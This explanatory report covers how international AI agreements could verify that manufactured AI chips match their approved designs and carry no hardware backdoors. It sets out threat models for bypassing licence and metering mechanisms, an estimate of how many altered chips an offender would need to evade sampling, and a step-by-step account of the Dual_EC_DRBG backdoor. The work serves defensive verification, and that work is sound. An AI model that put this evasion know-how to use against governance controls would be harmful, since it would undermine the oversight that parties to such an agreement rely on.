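# Verifying that manufactured AI chips match their approved designs and contain no backdoors

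## Why an AI agreement would need to check chips, and how a chip is made

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic behind AI models. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of these chips at once, and only a few companies design and manufacture the most advanced ones. Because the supply is concentrated, researchers have proposed using the chips to enforce international rules on AI. Under these proposals, a chip might record its use for inspectors, or stop working when its operator exceeds an agreed limit.

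The parties to an agreement can rely on a rule of that kind only as far as they have evidence that the chip contains the mechanism. They would need to know that the design includes what the designer promised and has no backdoor, a hidden feature that lets someone defeat, misuse or spy through the chip. They would also need to know that the chips leaving the factory match that design. No government or international body is known to inspect AI chips in this way. So far there are only proposals, and engineering methods that people developed for other purposes.

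Checking hardware is appealing partly because checking the AI itself is so hard. According to a United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI, the techniques for studying the inner workings of AI systems are still too weak to verify those workings reliably to another party, while computing power is one of the most promising things to verify. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, which itself advocates such tools.

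### Rules that a chip enforces

On-chip governance mechanisms are features built into a chip that report or limit its use, so that someone outside can check or enforce a rule. One example is an operating licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a regulator or the other party to the agreement issues a short digital message. The message can name one chip, an expiry date and an allowance, such as a number of calculations or a period of running time. The issuer signs it with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds. The chip checks the signature, counts down the allowance as it works, and stops when nothing is left. The chip needs no internet connection, because the operator can bring in each new licence on a drive. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann) calls this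 "offline licensing" and also mentions the "fixed set", which limits networking so that nobody can join the chips into large clusters.

With usage reports, by contrast, the chip keeps running and sends information out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the simplest form, an automatic notice when someone uses a chip for an unauthorised purpose. Scher and Thiergart discuss a more detailed kind, in which the chip occasionally saves a snapshot of its memory, or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents), and ideally signs it with its own private key. Inspectors can later compare these records with the work that the data centre declared. The signature ties a record to a particular key but doesn't show that the record is accurate. If someone has altered the circuit that takes the snapshot, the chip will sign a false record and the signature will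 still be valid.

A guarantee processor moves the job to a separate security chip, which would sit beside the AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the AI chip if anyone tampers with it. The security chip could count the AI chip's operations, log its memory contents or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be quicker than redesigning the AI chip, because the security chip can be much slower and simpler. They think it might take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit. Inspection would still be necessary, because all parties would have to trust both the enclosure and the security chip. However, a simpler chip should be easier to examine, and its makers could build safeguards into production.

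In each case the rule depends on a few small parts, such as the store that holds a key, the circuit that checks a signature, and the counter. A fault in any of them could defeat the rule while the chip still runs AI models at full speed, so a buyer who tests only performance would have no reason to notice. Scher and Thiergart consider an opponent that is a state with physical access to the chips and might spend billions of dollars to get around the checks. They think existing chips are probably insecure against such an opponent. Nvidia's H100, for instance, holds a private key, but it is unclear how well the chip protects it, and anyone who extracted the key could make another chip pass for the original.

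### From source design to working chip

Each of those small parts goes through several forms before it is made in silicon, and different companies are responsible for different forms. An inspector has to know which form they are examining.

The process starts at the design house, the company that designs the chip, such as Nvidia or AMD. Its engineers write the source design, usually called the RTL (for "register-transfer level"), in a hardware language such as SystemVerilog. The RTL looks like program text, but it describes circuits that all operate at once. Registers hold values, and logic works out the next values at each tick of a clock. A licence counter is still recognisable at this stage because the engineers have given it a name and perhaps a comment. Design houses commonly buy some finished blocks from suppliers, for example to handle memory or external connections, and a supplier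 may deliver a block in a form that the design house cannot fully read.

Software then translates the source design into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits drawn for one manufacturing process by the foundry (the company that manufactures the chip) or a specialist supplier. The design house normally runs this step itself, using tools from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. The tools merge, duplicate and rearrange logic to make the circuit smaller and faster, so the counter in the source design may become several hundred cells with machine-generated names. Engineers also add circuits solely to let factory testers set and read the chip's internal state. These circuits are legitimate and necessary, but an inspector will want to know about them because they could also give others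 access to the chip.

The next step is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Engineers at the design house or a contractor use further software to position each standard cell and route the wires between the cells. They send the layout to the foundry, usually as a GDSII file. The design house loses direct control at this hand-over, which is called tape-out. Tape-out is also the last point at which the whole chip exists as a single file that an inspector could approve and keep.

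The foundry, which for most leading AI chips is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), turns the layout into a mask set, the patterned plates used to print it onto silicon. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, and a set costs many millions of dollars. The foundry deliberately distorts the layout's shapes on the masks to cancel out optical effects in printing, and adds filler shapes to keep the chip's surface even. A naive comparison between mask and layout would therefore show many differences, nearly all of them legitimate.

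Once the masks are ready, the foundry spends a few months processing wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. It forms the transistors first and then builds layers of metal wiring above them. Each wafer carries many copies of the same circuit. After a first electrical test, a saw cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, each with one copy of the circuit. AI dies are very large. The H100's die holds 80 billion transistors and measures 814 square millimetres, so only about sixty fit on a wafer.

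To turn dies into a usable chip, the foundry or a separate assembly company mounts one or more of them in a package, typically next to stacks of memory from another manufacturer such as SK Hynix. Inspecting the main die therefore does not cover everything in the package. Testers then examine the finished part. Some defects are normal on a die this size, and manufacturers salvage many units by permanently switching off the faulty areas, so two untampered chips from the same masks can behave differently. At around this stage each chip can also receive its own identity and secret keys, so part of what makes a licence work may not be in the layout.

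The last step is adding firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. The design house writes it, signs it and can replace it years after the sale. Even if the silicon matches its layout perfectly, the chip can break an agreement by running the wrong firmware. Scher and Thiergart think it may be possible to add operating licences to current AI chips through firmware alone, but they consider the result very unlikely to be secure against state actors unless other measures, such as security cameras, protect the hardware. They also want rollback protection, which stops an operator from reinstalling an older version that lacks the licence requirement.

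The stage at which a change is made affects how many chips carry it. A change to the source design, the netlist or the layout goes into every chip the foundry makes from it. A change to the masks does too, unless the foundry keeps a second set and uses it for only some of the wafers. Someone who tampers with chips during packaging, or when the keys are loaded, can target individual chips. Research papers call a malicious change to the circuit itself a hardware Trojan, and most of the work on detecting them concerns the stages up to the wafer.

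### The proposal to inspect designs and sampled chips

Scher and Thiergart wrote their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. It covers dozens of ways to verify an agreement, including chip inspection. They worry that a state might subvert the governance mechanisms during production, for instance by planting a backdoor. To guard against this, a small group of experts from each country would serve as international inspectors and evaluate the chip designs. Inspectors would then confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips from the factory implement the intended design. Similar tests might be needed at many points during a chip's development.

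*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025 edition) rates this measure's feasibility as "Medium" in its tables and estimates that it would take one to four years.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time to design and implement |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of key production facilities | High | under 1 year |
| Physical inspection and monitoring of chip factories | High | under 1 year |
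| Documented chain of custody for chips and components | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Operating licences on current chips, through firmware | Medium | 1–3 years |
| **Evaluation of designs and testing of chips** | **Medium** | **1–4 years** |
| Security processor and enclosure fitted to AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. For all the ratings, they assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also assume that the thousands of people many of the measures would need in practice would be available. They describe these as "very optimistic assumptions". They have low confidence in most of the figures, which they call "preliminary, quick, estimates".

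The rating is an informed guess that the job is possible, and planning a treaty timetable around it would be a mistake. The entry is a single paragraph with a short note. It gives no sample size or test method and, unlike many nearby entries, cites no earlier work. The range of one to four years is also hard to interpret. The upper end may allow for inspectors testing a chip repeatedly during its development, in which case they could not finish before the developers do.

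Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors who wanted to sample chips where they are made would have few places to visit. Inspectors could miss a factory built in secret, but Scher and Thiergart think intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would probably expose one.

### Distrust in both directions

In the best-known dispute so far, Chinese officials demanded evidence about an American chip. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to fit within US export limits. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and to "submit relevant proof materials". Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia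 to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) gives the regulator's two grounds. American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts had, in the regulator's words, "revealed" that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

An Nvidia spokesperson denied to the Associated Press that the company's chips contain backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025).

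The regulator did not publicly identify a particular circuit or piece of firmware, so the episode is not evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. But Nvidia's denial could not settle the question either. Even if Nvidia had handed over the complete source design, the regulator would still have had to confirm that the design contained no hidden functions and that the H20s in Chinese data centres were made from it. An AI agreement would raise the same two questions, and an American inspector would have good reason to ask them about a chip from a Chinese foundry.

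The dispute also shows that a circuit that reports a chip's location or shuts it down remotely could be either a governance mechanism or a backdoor. Which one it is depends on whether both sides have agreed to it, know exactly what it does, and know who holds the keys. If an inspection only confirmed that an agreed shutdown function was present, a party in China's position would still worry about a second, undisclosed way of triggering it.

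### The US Chip Security Act

The tracking proposal behind that dispute was apparently the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The first version, *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Bill Huizenga's office, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Huizenga's office. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports both accounts. Nvidia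 put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The text includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress is on track to pass the bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

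The Act might not require anyone to inspect silicon. The fullest guide to its requirements is the version that Huizenga (2026) offered for the defence bill in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, though negotiators may have changed the wording since. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips to verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. The definition is broad enough to include audits at the buyer's site, attestations by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and "ping" systems that estimate a chip's location from its exchanges with a server in a known place. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits are only one of about four options in the March version. The audits are also only "periodic",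 whereas an inspector would want them to be random or at very short notice.

These audits establish where chips are and how many there are. The June text does not require anyone to review a design for backdoors, open a chip or compare one with its layout. It provides for later studies of ways to prevent tampering, including whether those methods might introduce new vulnerabilities, and the Secretary could then require stronger mechanisms. It does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the requirements to a company that fabricates chips without designing them. A pure foundry such as TSMC might have to do little more than supply information for the Commerce Department's records.

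## Deciding what the inspection must rule out

The audits in the US bill would show the parties where chips are. To find out what the chips contain, inspectors need a claim that evidence could disprove, and "this chip is trustworthy" is too vague for that. CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, a white paper from a Washington think tank, warns that "trusted chips" will keep meaning different things to different people. It advises policymakers to agree on specific objectives instead of a definition.

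For an on-chip governance mechanism such as an operating licence, four claims cover most of what the parties want to know:

- The mechanism is present. The design and the sampled chips both contain the circuit that checks the licence, the store for its key and the counter.
- It works. The chip refuses a forged or expired licence, counts correctly and stops at the limit.
- Nobody can bypass it. There is no other way to run AI models at full speed, for instance through a test port or a counter that the operator can reset.
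- It gives nobody hidden control or information. The chip obeys only the commands that the parties have listed, from the key holders they have listed, and sends out only the data they agreed to.

A chip's metering feature can be present and work correctly, yet still be useless. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its calculations, and that adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter its use. But these counters were designed for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them. Ansari considers this the weakest of three metering designs against a determined opponent.

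Inspectors can show that the circuit is present and works by finding it and testing it. It is harder to show that the chip has no bypass or hidden control. If a secret 128-bit command could switch the licence check off, a tester sending a billion commands a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Evidence that these features are absent therefore has to come mainly from examining the design and the silicon.

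The US National Security Agency (NSA), which advises defence programmes on chip security, already has this broader goal. Its *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) describes hardware assurance as an evidence-supported level of confidence that a device and its configuration "do not contain unexpected characteristics or exhibit unintended behaviors". Including configuration is useful for AI chips, where the firmware and keys matter as much as the circuit.

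### Who might alter a chip

Inspectors also need to decide whom they suspect, because a check that would catch one company may miss another. The motives below are working assumptions, since no public case has established any of them for an AI chip.

| Suspect | Possible motive | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Chip buyer's state | Do more computing than the agreement allows, or copy a protected model | Holds the finished chips for years; might recruit someone in the supply chain |
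| Chipmaker's state | Spy on foreign buyers, disable their chips, or exempt its own | Can order companies on its territory to help and to keep quiet |
| Design house | Obey its government, keep a private way in for repairs, or hide an embarrassing fault | Source design, netlist, layout and the keys that sign firmware |
| Supplier of design tools or components | Obey its government, or reach many customers' chips at once | Software that generates the circuit, or a finished block that the design house cannot fully read |
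| Foundry | Obey its government, or take payment from a buyer | Layout, masks and wafers |
| Packager | Take payment from a buyer, or pass off cheaper dies as genuine | Bare dies, the connections between them, and sometimes final tests and key loading |

A buyer's state would like the mechanism to be weak, while a chipmaker's state might like it to do more than the parties agreed. Aarne and Petrie (2025) run into this problem in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on guarantee processors, when they consider letting each bloc of countries build the protective hardware for the other bloc's chips. They think this could work for the tamper-proof enclosure, since the builder would want it to be hard to defeat. But they reject it for the guarantee processor, because a bloc that planted a flaw in the licence mechanism might use that flaw to restrict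 its rival's chips.

A state that makes and uses AI chips has both motives. It could supply sound chips to foreign buyers and altered ones to its own data centres, or the reverse. Inspectors who checked only exports, or only chips for domestic use, could miss the altered ones.

How far the buyer's state would go also matters. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A chip that shows permanent signs of tampering may be enough to deter a covert offender, which wants to avoid getting caught, but an open offender doesn't mind leaving evidence. Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should aim to reveal tampering rather than have to be tamper-proof, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards aim to reveal the diversion of nuclear material. That seems right for violations that take months, but it's less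 convincing for the theft of a model, because the offender may already have the model by the time anyone looks at the chip.

The company that packages the chip is easy to overlook as a possible source of tampering. *InterPUF* (2026), a scheme for authenticating the separate dies in a package, assumes that no company in the supply chain is fully trustworthy. Its threat model includes a packager that tampers with the routing between dies or probes the connections, and a die supplier that sends counterfeit or reused parts. It does not cover dies designed to be malicious, which would need other defences.

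As many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery, according to *ZTEE*, an essay on hardware supply chains by the blockchain research group Flashbots. Any party that loads a secret key into the chip can keep a copy and use it to sign reports that appear to come from the chip. The chip still matches its layout exactly, so no physical examination will reveal the copy. Inspectors would have to rule this out by watching how the factory creates the keys, or by requiring a design in which the chip generates its own.

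### Accidental flaws and deliberate backdoors

Manufacturers of large processors publish long lists of known design faults in products already on sale, and some faults have the same effect as a backdoor. Suppose inspectors discover that a test port stays open after the factory should have locked it, and that anyone who connects to it can reset the licence counter. An engineer may have forgotten to lock the port, or someone may have left it open on purpose. A careful saboteur would prefer this kind of flaw because it has an innocent explanation. The gates and wires are the same either way, so inspectors couldn't tell which happened even from a perfect image of the chip.

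Cryptography has had the same difficulty. Aarne and Petrie mention two US encryption standards that people have suspected the NSA of weakening. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator, relied on two constants whose origin the standard did not explain. In 2007 cryptographers showed that whoever chose the constants could have picked them so as to be able to predict the generator's output. Outsiders could see from the published design that a backdoor was possible, but not whether anyone had the secret needed to use it. Critics also distrusted the unexplained tables in DES, a cipher from the 1970s, but these later turned out to strengthen it against an attack that was not public at the time. An odd design choice is therefore a reason to ask questions, but weak evidence of sabotage.

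The inspection claim is better worded in terms of what a flaw lets someone do, without mentioning intent. The NSA's definition does this by covering known vulnerabilities as well as an adversary's influence. Aarne and Petrie also want those overseeing production to look for both kinds of security flaw.

The drawback is that inspectors will find many more flaws than backdoors, and no large chip would pass if every flaw counted. The parties could limit the claim to flaws that affect one of the four properties above. A rounding error in the licence counter would then count, but one in the arithmetic used for AI models would not. Intent matters later, when the parties decide how to respond, and the evidence for it will mostly come from design records and staff interviews.

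### How many altered chips an offender needs

The number of altered chips that inspectors should worry about depends on the offender's aim. Aarne and Petrie distinguish three aims. Breaking rules on AI development, such as a limit on training, would require many compromised chips. Breaking rules on deployment or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) would be possible with a few, though doing so at scale would take more. Extracting a powerful model from the protected system "may only require compromising one device". Presumably, a single altered device that still passed as approved could receive the model and copy it out.

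To train a model, an offender needs roughly C / (r × t) altered chips, where C is the number of calculations in the training run, r is the number of useful calculations each chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose an agreement forbids unlicensed runs above 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, as Ansari explains. An H100 might sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second in training, or roughly 40 per cent of its peak. A 100-day run would then take about 2,900 altered chips.

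An offender willing to wait a year would need only about 800 altered chips. With chips five times as fast, it would need about 160. The parties should therefore assume a patient offender, and they would have to revise the number for each new generation of chips. They should also add up altered chips across all the shipments an offender could collect from, since 800 chips could arrive as 100 in each of eight deliveries. An offender that also has older chips without the mechanism would need fewer altered ones.

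To disable a rival country's AI industry, a chipmaker's government would need to put a backdoor in a large share of that country's chips. To spy on one laboratory, it might need to alter only a few chips in the right building. Someone who has copied a cryptographic key may not need to alter any chips.

Random sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against illicit training but a poor one against the theft of a model. If only one chip had been altered and inspectors tested one in every thousand, they would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. To guard against theft, the parties would need to test every chip or ensure that the security of valuable models didn't depend on any one chip being sound.

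Altered chips are not always easier to detect when there are many of them, however. If the change is in the design or the only mask set, every chip in a sample will be altered, but inspectors may not recognise the alteration. Comparing the chips with one another won't help, as Flashbots points out, because they all contain the same hidden circuit. Inspectors need to compare them with a reference that the offender could not influence.

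### When suspects work together

The suspects may also cooperate. On 30 June 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published a method for assessing this threat in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025). The method rates the threat posed by each group of colluding adversaries from 0 to 10. The analyst starts with every relevant adversary working together, which scores 10, then removes one at a time and judges how far the threat falls.

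The case study on malicious circuits has five steps. The analyst starts with the adversary's intent, which here is to infiltrate a chip to make it unusable, send out sensitive information or receive signals that make it misbehave. The analyst then chooses a specific threat. Malicious changes can also be made to circuit boards or firmware, but the case study considers only circuits added inside the chip.

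In the third step, the analyst works out who could add such a circuit. Rekhi and colleagues narrow this down to people involved in design, integration (where engineers combine their own work with blocks from other companies) and manufacturing. Earlier researchers had inserted test Trojans into netlists and into a finished layout, which shows that these stages are realistic places to look. Rekhi and colleagues rule out the stage where a company loads keys and data, and everything after delivery. They still treat testing as critical, because a compromised tester could let altered chips through without adding anything to them. An inspection regime would have to consider the same risk in its own laboratory.

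In the fourth step, the analyst scores the threat. It scores 10 if the designer, integrator and manufacturer all collude, 8 if only the manufacturer is left out, and 6 if only the designer is. The designer matters more because it knows the chip's internals and can pick an extremely rare combination of inputs to activate the malicious circuit. A manufacturer has to add hardware to a layout that someone else has finished, which is easier to detect. The integrator matters less than the designer but more than the manufacturer. In the last step, the analyst weighs cost against security and decides which stages to protect.

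These scores are based on judgement rather than measurement, and they show only order. An 8 is worse than a 6, but the method can't show by how much. Rekhi and colleagues made the scale relative so that analysts could build their own around what matters to them, such as an attack's duration or chance of success. The ranking also changes with the attacker's aim. In their second case study, on stealing a design that its owner has deliberately scrambled, the manufacturer is a strong adversary even alone because it has seen so many other companies' designs.

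Rekhi and colleagues' better argument about collusion is that colluders can pool their knowledge and access. In the malicious-circuit case, they also argue that more colluders will insert more Trojans, so at least one is more likely to escape detection. That argument fits an AI agreement badly, because more Trojans also give inspectors more chances to find one, and a single confirmed find could expose the whole scheme.

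A treaty would most naturally apply the method by grouping companies by the government that can give them orders. A Chinese inspector examining an American design made in Taiwan might worry most about the design house and its American suppliers acting together, which is close to the group that scores 8. An American inspector examining a chip that Chinese companies both designed and manufactured would have to plan for a group that scores 10. If the design house is part of the scheme, the approved layout may already contain the backdoor, and every chip will match it. Comparing chips with the layout is useful for detecting a dishonest foundry only if someone has independently reviewed the design.

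Flashbots suggests stating such assumptions openly, for example that a chip is secure if at least k of n named parties are honest. Each government can then more easily see whether it can accept the result. A government probably can't accept it if the k honest parties could all be companies from the other side's bloc.

### Matching the effort to the chip

Checking every part of every chip against the worst group of suspects would be too expensive. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) instead propose tiers of assurance, with the most demanding checks for the products and workflows where a successful attack would do the most damage. Their threat model runs from design through manufacturing. After evaluating existing countermeasures, they conclude that no single technique gives sufficient protection and recommend several overlapping defences. They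 also suggest that neutral third-party authorities carry out the verification, and that data be shared in ways that protect companies' secrets.

A single technique is not enough, partly because different alterations leave traces in different places. A malicious block from an outside supplier becomes part of the approved layout, so comparing the chip with that layout will not expose it. A dopant-level Trojan changes the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves but not the wiring, so images of the wiring look normal. Die substitution, in which someone swaps in a different piece of silicon, may affect only a few packages in a production run.

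The NSA's scheme for US defence systems has three tiers, based on what would happen if a system failed or an adversary subverted it. In the lowest tier, essential military capabilities would remain available. In the middle tier, the consequences would be grave, but there are backups and the failure would not spread across many systems. The highest tier is for systems whose failure might threaten the US government's existence or spread through its forces. An agreement meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would presumably belong in this tier.

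The level determines which threats a programme has to address. The NSA rates each threat by the access, technology and investment the adversary needs, and by how valuable and controllable its effects would be. Investment, for example, ranges from minimal resources to a priority directed at national scale.

Less important components can be assigned a lower level, so inspectors could concentrate on the licence circuit and examine the thousands of identical arithmetic units around it less closely. However, the NSA says a component must not receive a lower level than another with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. Its example is a simple power-management part whose subversion might be catastrophic for the whole system. On an AI chip, inspectors would probably have to apply the licence circuit's level to the test ports, the clock and power controls, and anything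 else that can write to the licence counter.

Guidance for the most demanding cases is still incomplete. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists best practices up to the highest level for field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips that customers can rewire after purchase. On 25 August 2026, the NSA published guidance for application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), fixed custom chips that are closer to AI chips, but only for the lowest level. It also released a catalogue that sorts threats into 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Rambus, which sells chip-security technology, reports that the new guidance mainly addresses packages with a single die and leaves out firmware. AI chips usually have several dies and depend heavily on firmware, so treaty inspectors would have to write much of the highest-level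 guidance themselves.

### A sample inspection claim

Suppose the parties suspect that a foundry is secretly supplying altered chips to a buyer's state that wants to train a model without a licence. A separate review has already cleared the design. The patient offender in the earlier calculation needed about 800 H100s, so the parties choose that as the number to detect. They also choose a detection probability of 95 per cent, which has to allow for tests that fail to recognise an altered chip as well as for the luck of the draw. A stricter figure would cost more, and the choice is political as much as technical. Their claim might read:

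> The component is the licence checker of chip model X, together with its key store, its counter and every circuit that can change them. The suspect is the foundry, acting without help from the design house, the packager or the inspectors' laboratory. A chip is altered if its circuit differs from the approved layout in a way that lets it run without a valid licence. If 800 or more of the 100,000 chips shipped to the buyer's state this year are altered, the inspection will have at least a 95 per cent chance of identifying at least one.

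## Reviewing the design for backdoors

The sample claim assumed that a separate review had cleared the design. That review has to come before any checks on finished chips, because a chip that faithfully copies a compromised layout will pass every later comparison with that layout. According to *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, an article on defending chip designs, there is no basis for checking the foundry without a "golden design" that people have good reason to trust.

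*LLM for SoC Security* (Saha, Tarek and colleagues, 2023) estimates that checking the design takes more than 70 per cent of the time and resources in chip design. But engineers mainly check that a chip does what it was designed to do and rarely check whether it does anything else, according to CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, which reports on a 2013 workshop of academics, companies and US officials.

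Engineers can check that a chip does what it should by comparing its behaviour with its specification. Checking that it does nothing it shouldn't is harder, because a specification generally leaves out what the chip must not do. CCC and SRC say that early design descriptions are often deliberately vague about security so that engineers can choose how to build the chip. A secret command that unlocks the chip might therefore not violate the specification, and ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

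### Reading the design and asking for reasons

Having experts read the design is the most flexible way to review it. An experienced engineer might notice that a test port can write to more registers than it needs to, or that a licence counter has a second reset wire with no stated purpose. Nobody can read the whole design of an AI chip this closely, so reviewers would start with the licence checker, key store and counter, then move on to everything that can affect them.

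Aarne and Petrie want the designers to justify each choice in detail to reviewers from the other side. If the designers can't explain why a choice serves the chip's purpose better than the alternatives, the reviewers can ask them to change it without having to show that anyone meant harm.

Reviewers need explanations of odd design choices because legitimate security hardware is full of them. For example, the start-up code for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, checks some values twice and represents true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so that a single flipped bit can't turn a refusal into an approval. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reader who doesn't know the reason for such a precaution may report it as redundant code or fail to notice where it is missing.

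Even well-informed experts disagree about whether a reported problem is a real security bug. MacDonald and colleagues asked maintainers of Caliptra, an open-source security design for data-centre chips, to judge such reports. On the 56 reports that more than one maintainer judged, they agreed only 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. One gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself, and another to whether a required precaution was missing. The maintainers worked on the same project and had the same written definition, so inspectors from rival states would probably disagree more, unless they settled their criteria on practice cases first.

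The design of Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator with two unexplained constants, remained suspect even though anyone could read it. NIST published it in 2006. The constants are two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding s copies of P together gives another point, sP. Computing sP from s is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from sP to s.

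The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP, then uses the new s to compute sQ and outputs most of that point's x-coordinate. Suppose whoever chose the constants P and Q knows a number e for which P = eQ. They can take one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, and recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by e gives e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. From then on they can predict everything the generator produces.

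Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007. Calculating e from P and Q is as hard as breaking the curve, so nobody could settle the matter by studying the standard. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014, after press reports based on leaked documents implicated the NSA.

A chip containing this generator could pass every technical check, because it would match its specification exactly. The better defence is to ask where the constants came from. Designers can derive them by a public method, such as hashing a well-known phrase, which leaves little freedom to choose values with a hidden relationship. This matters for AI chips because they need unpredictable numbers to create their own secret keys.

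### Proving that the chip runs only with a valid licence

Formal verification checks a design by mathematical proof. An engineer writes a rule, called a property, and software translates the circuit into logic and searches all its possible behaviour for a violation. The software either proves that the property always holds or produces a counterexample, a list of inputs for each clock cycle that leads to a violation. On large circuits, it may run out of time before doing either.

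Suppose a licence block sends out a signal called RUN, which switches on the chip's arithmetic units. Another signal, VALID, is 1 only when the chip holds a correctly signed, unexpired licence with some allowance left. The property "the chip runs only if the licence is valid" then becomes:

> At every clock tick, if RUN is 1, then VALID is 1.

The software can prove this by induction. It first shows that the property holds just after a reset, when RUN is 0. It then shows that from any state that satisfies the property, no combination of inputs can lead to a state that violates it at the next tick. Together these steps prove the property for operation of any length, though engineers often have to supply extra facts about the circuit for the second step to work.

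Suppose someone has added a circuit that sets RUN to 1 when it receives a secret 128-bit command. A tester could never find this command by trial and error, but formal verification software treats the command as an unknown and solves for a value that makes RUN 1 while VALID is 0. The wiring of the added circuit encodes the secret command, so the software can return it as a counterexample.

The result depends on what the engineers assumed. *ATLAS* (Tashdid, Tasnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a proven property as one that the source design upholds "under the stated assumptions". If the engineers assumed that test mode was off, for instance, their proof doesn't cover a bypass through the test port. CCC and SRC suggest treating the other components on a chip as deliberately malicious. For the licence block, that would mean letting every incoming signal take any value at any time. Reviewers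 would also need to prove that the arithmetic units stay off when RUN is 0, since a bypass could ignore that signal.

Even if its assumptions are sound, a proof establishes only the property being proved. A second hidden circuit could copy the chip's private key, or an AI model's parameters, to a debugging pin without affecting RUN or VALID. The property would still hold and the proof would still be correct. The proof would not rule out a secret shutdown command either, because a chip that does not run cannot break a rule about when it may run.

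| Property to prove | Backdoor it would expose | Backdoors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The chip runs only if the licence is valid | A command that bypasses the licence | A secret shutdown; a leak of keys or models |
| The chip runs whenever the licence is valid, unless a listed fault occurs | A secret shutdown | A licence bypass; a leak of keys or models |
| The private key affects no output except signed reports | A circuit that copies the key to a debugging pin | A licence bypass; a secret shutdown; a leak hidden in the reports |

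Reviewers can keep adding properties to check, but they have no way to know that the list is complete. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* lists the lack of a formal model of hardware backdoors as one of the field's open problems. Without such a model, nobody can write "this chip has no backdoor" as a property and have software prove it.

Unspecified behaviour is one place to look for more properties. Designers often leave a circuit's response to certain conditions undefined because they expect those conditions never to arise, and a saboteur can exploit the gap. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) targets Trojans of this kind. Reviewers could reasonably ask the designers of a licence block to define every case.

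### Tracking where secrets can flow

The key property in the table is an example of information-flow tracking. An engineer labels certain data, such as the contents of the key store, as secret, and software follows the label through the circuit. Whenever a secret value can influence the output of a logic gate, the software labels that output secret too. If the label reaches a pin or register that an outsider can read, reviewers have found either a leak or a flow that needs an explanation.

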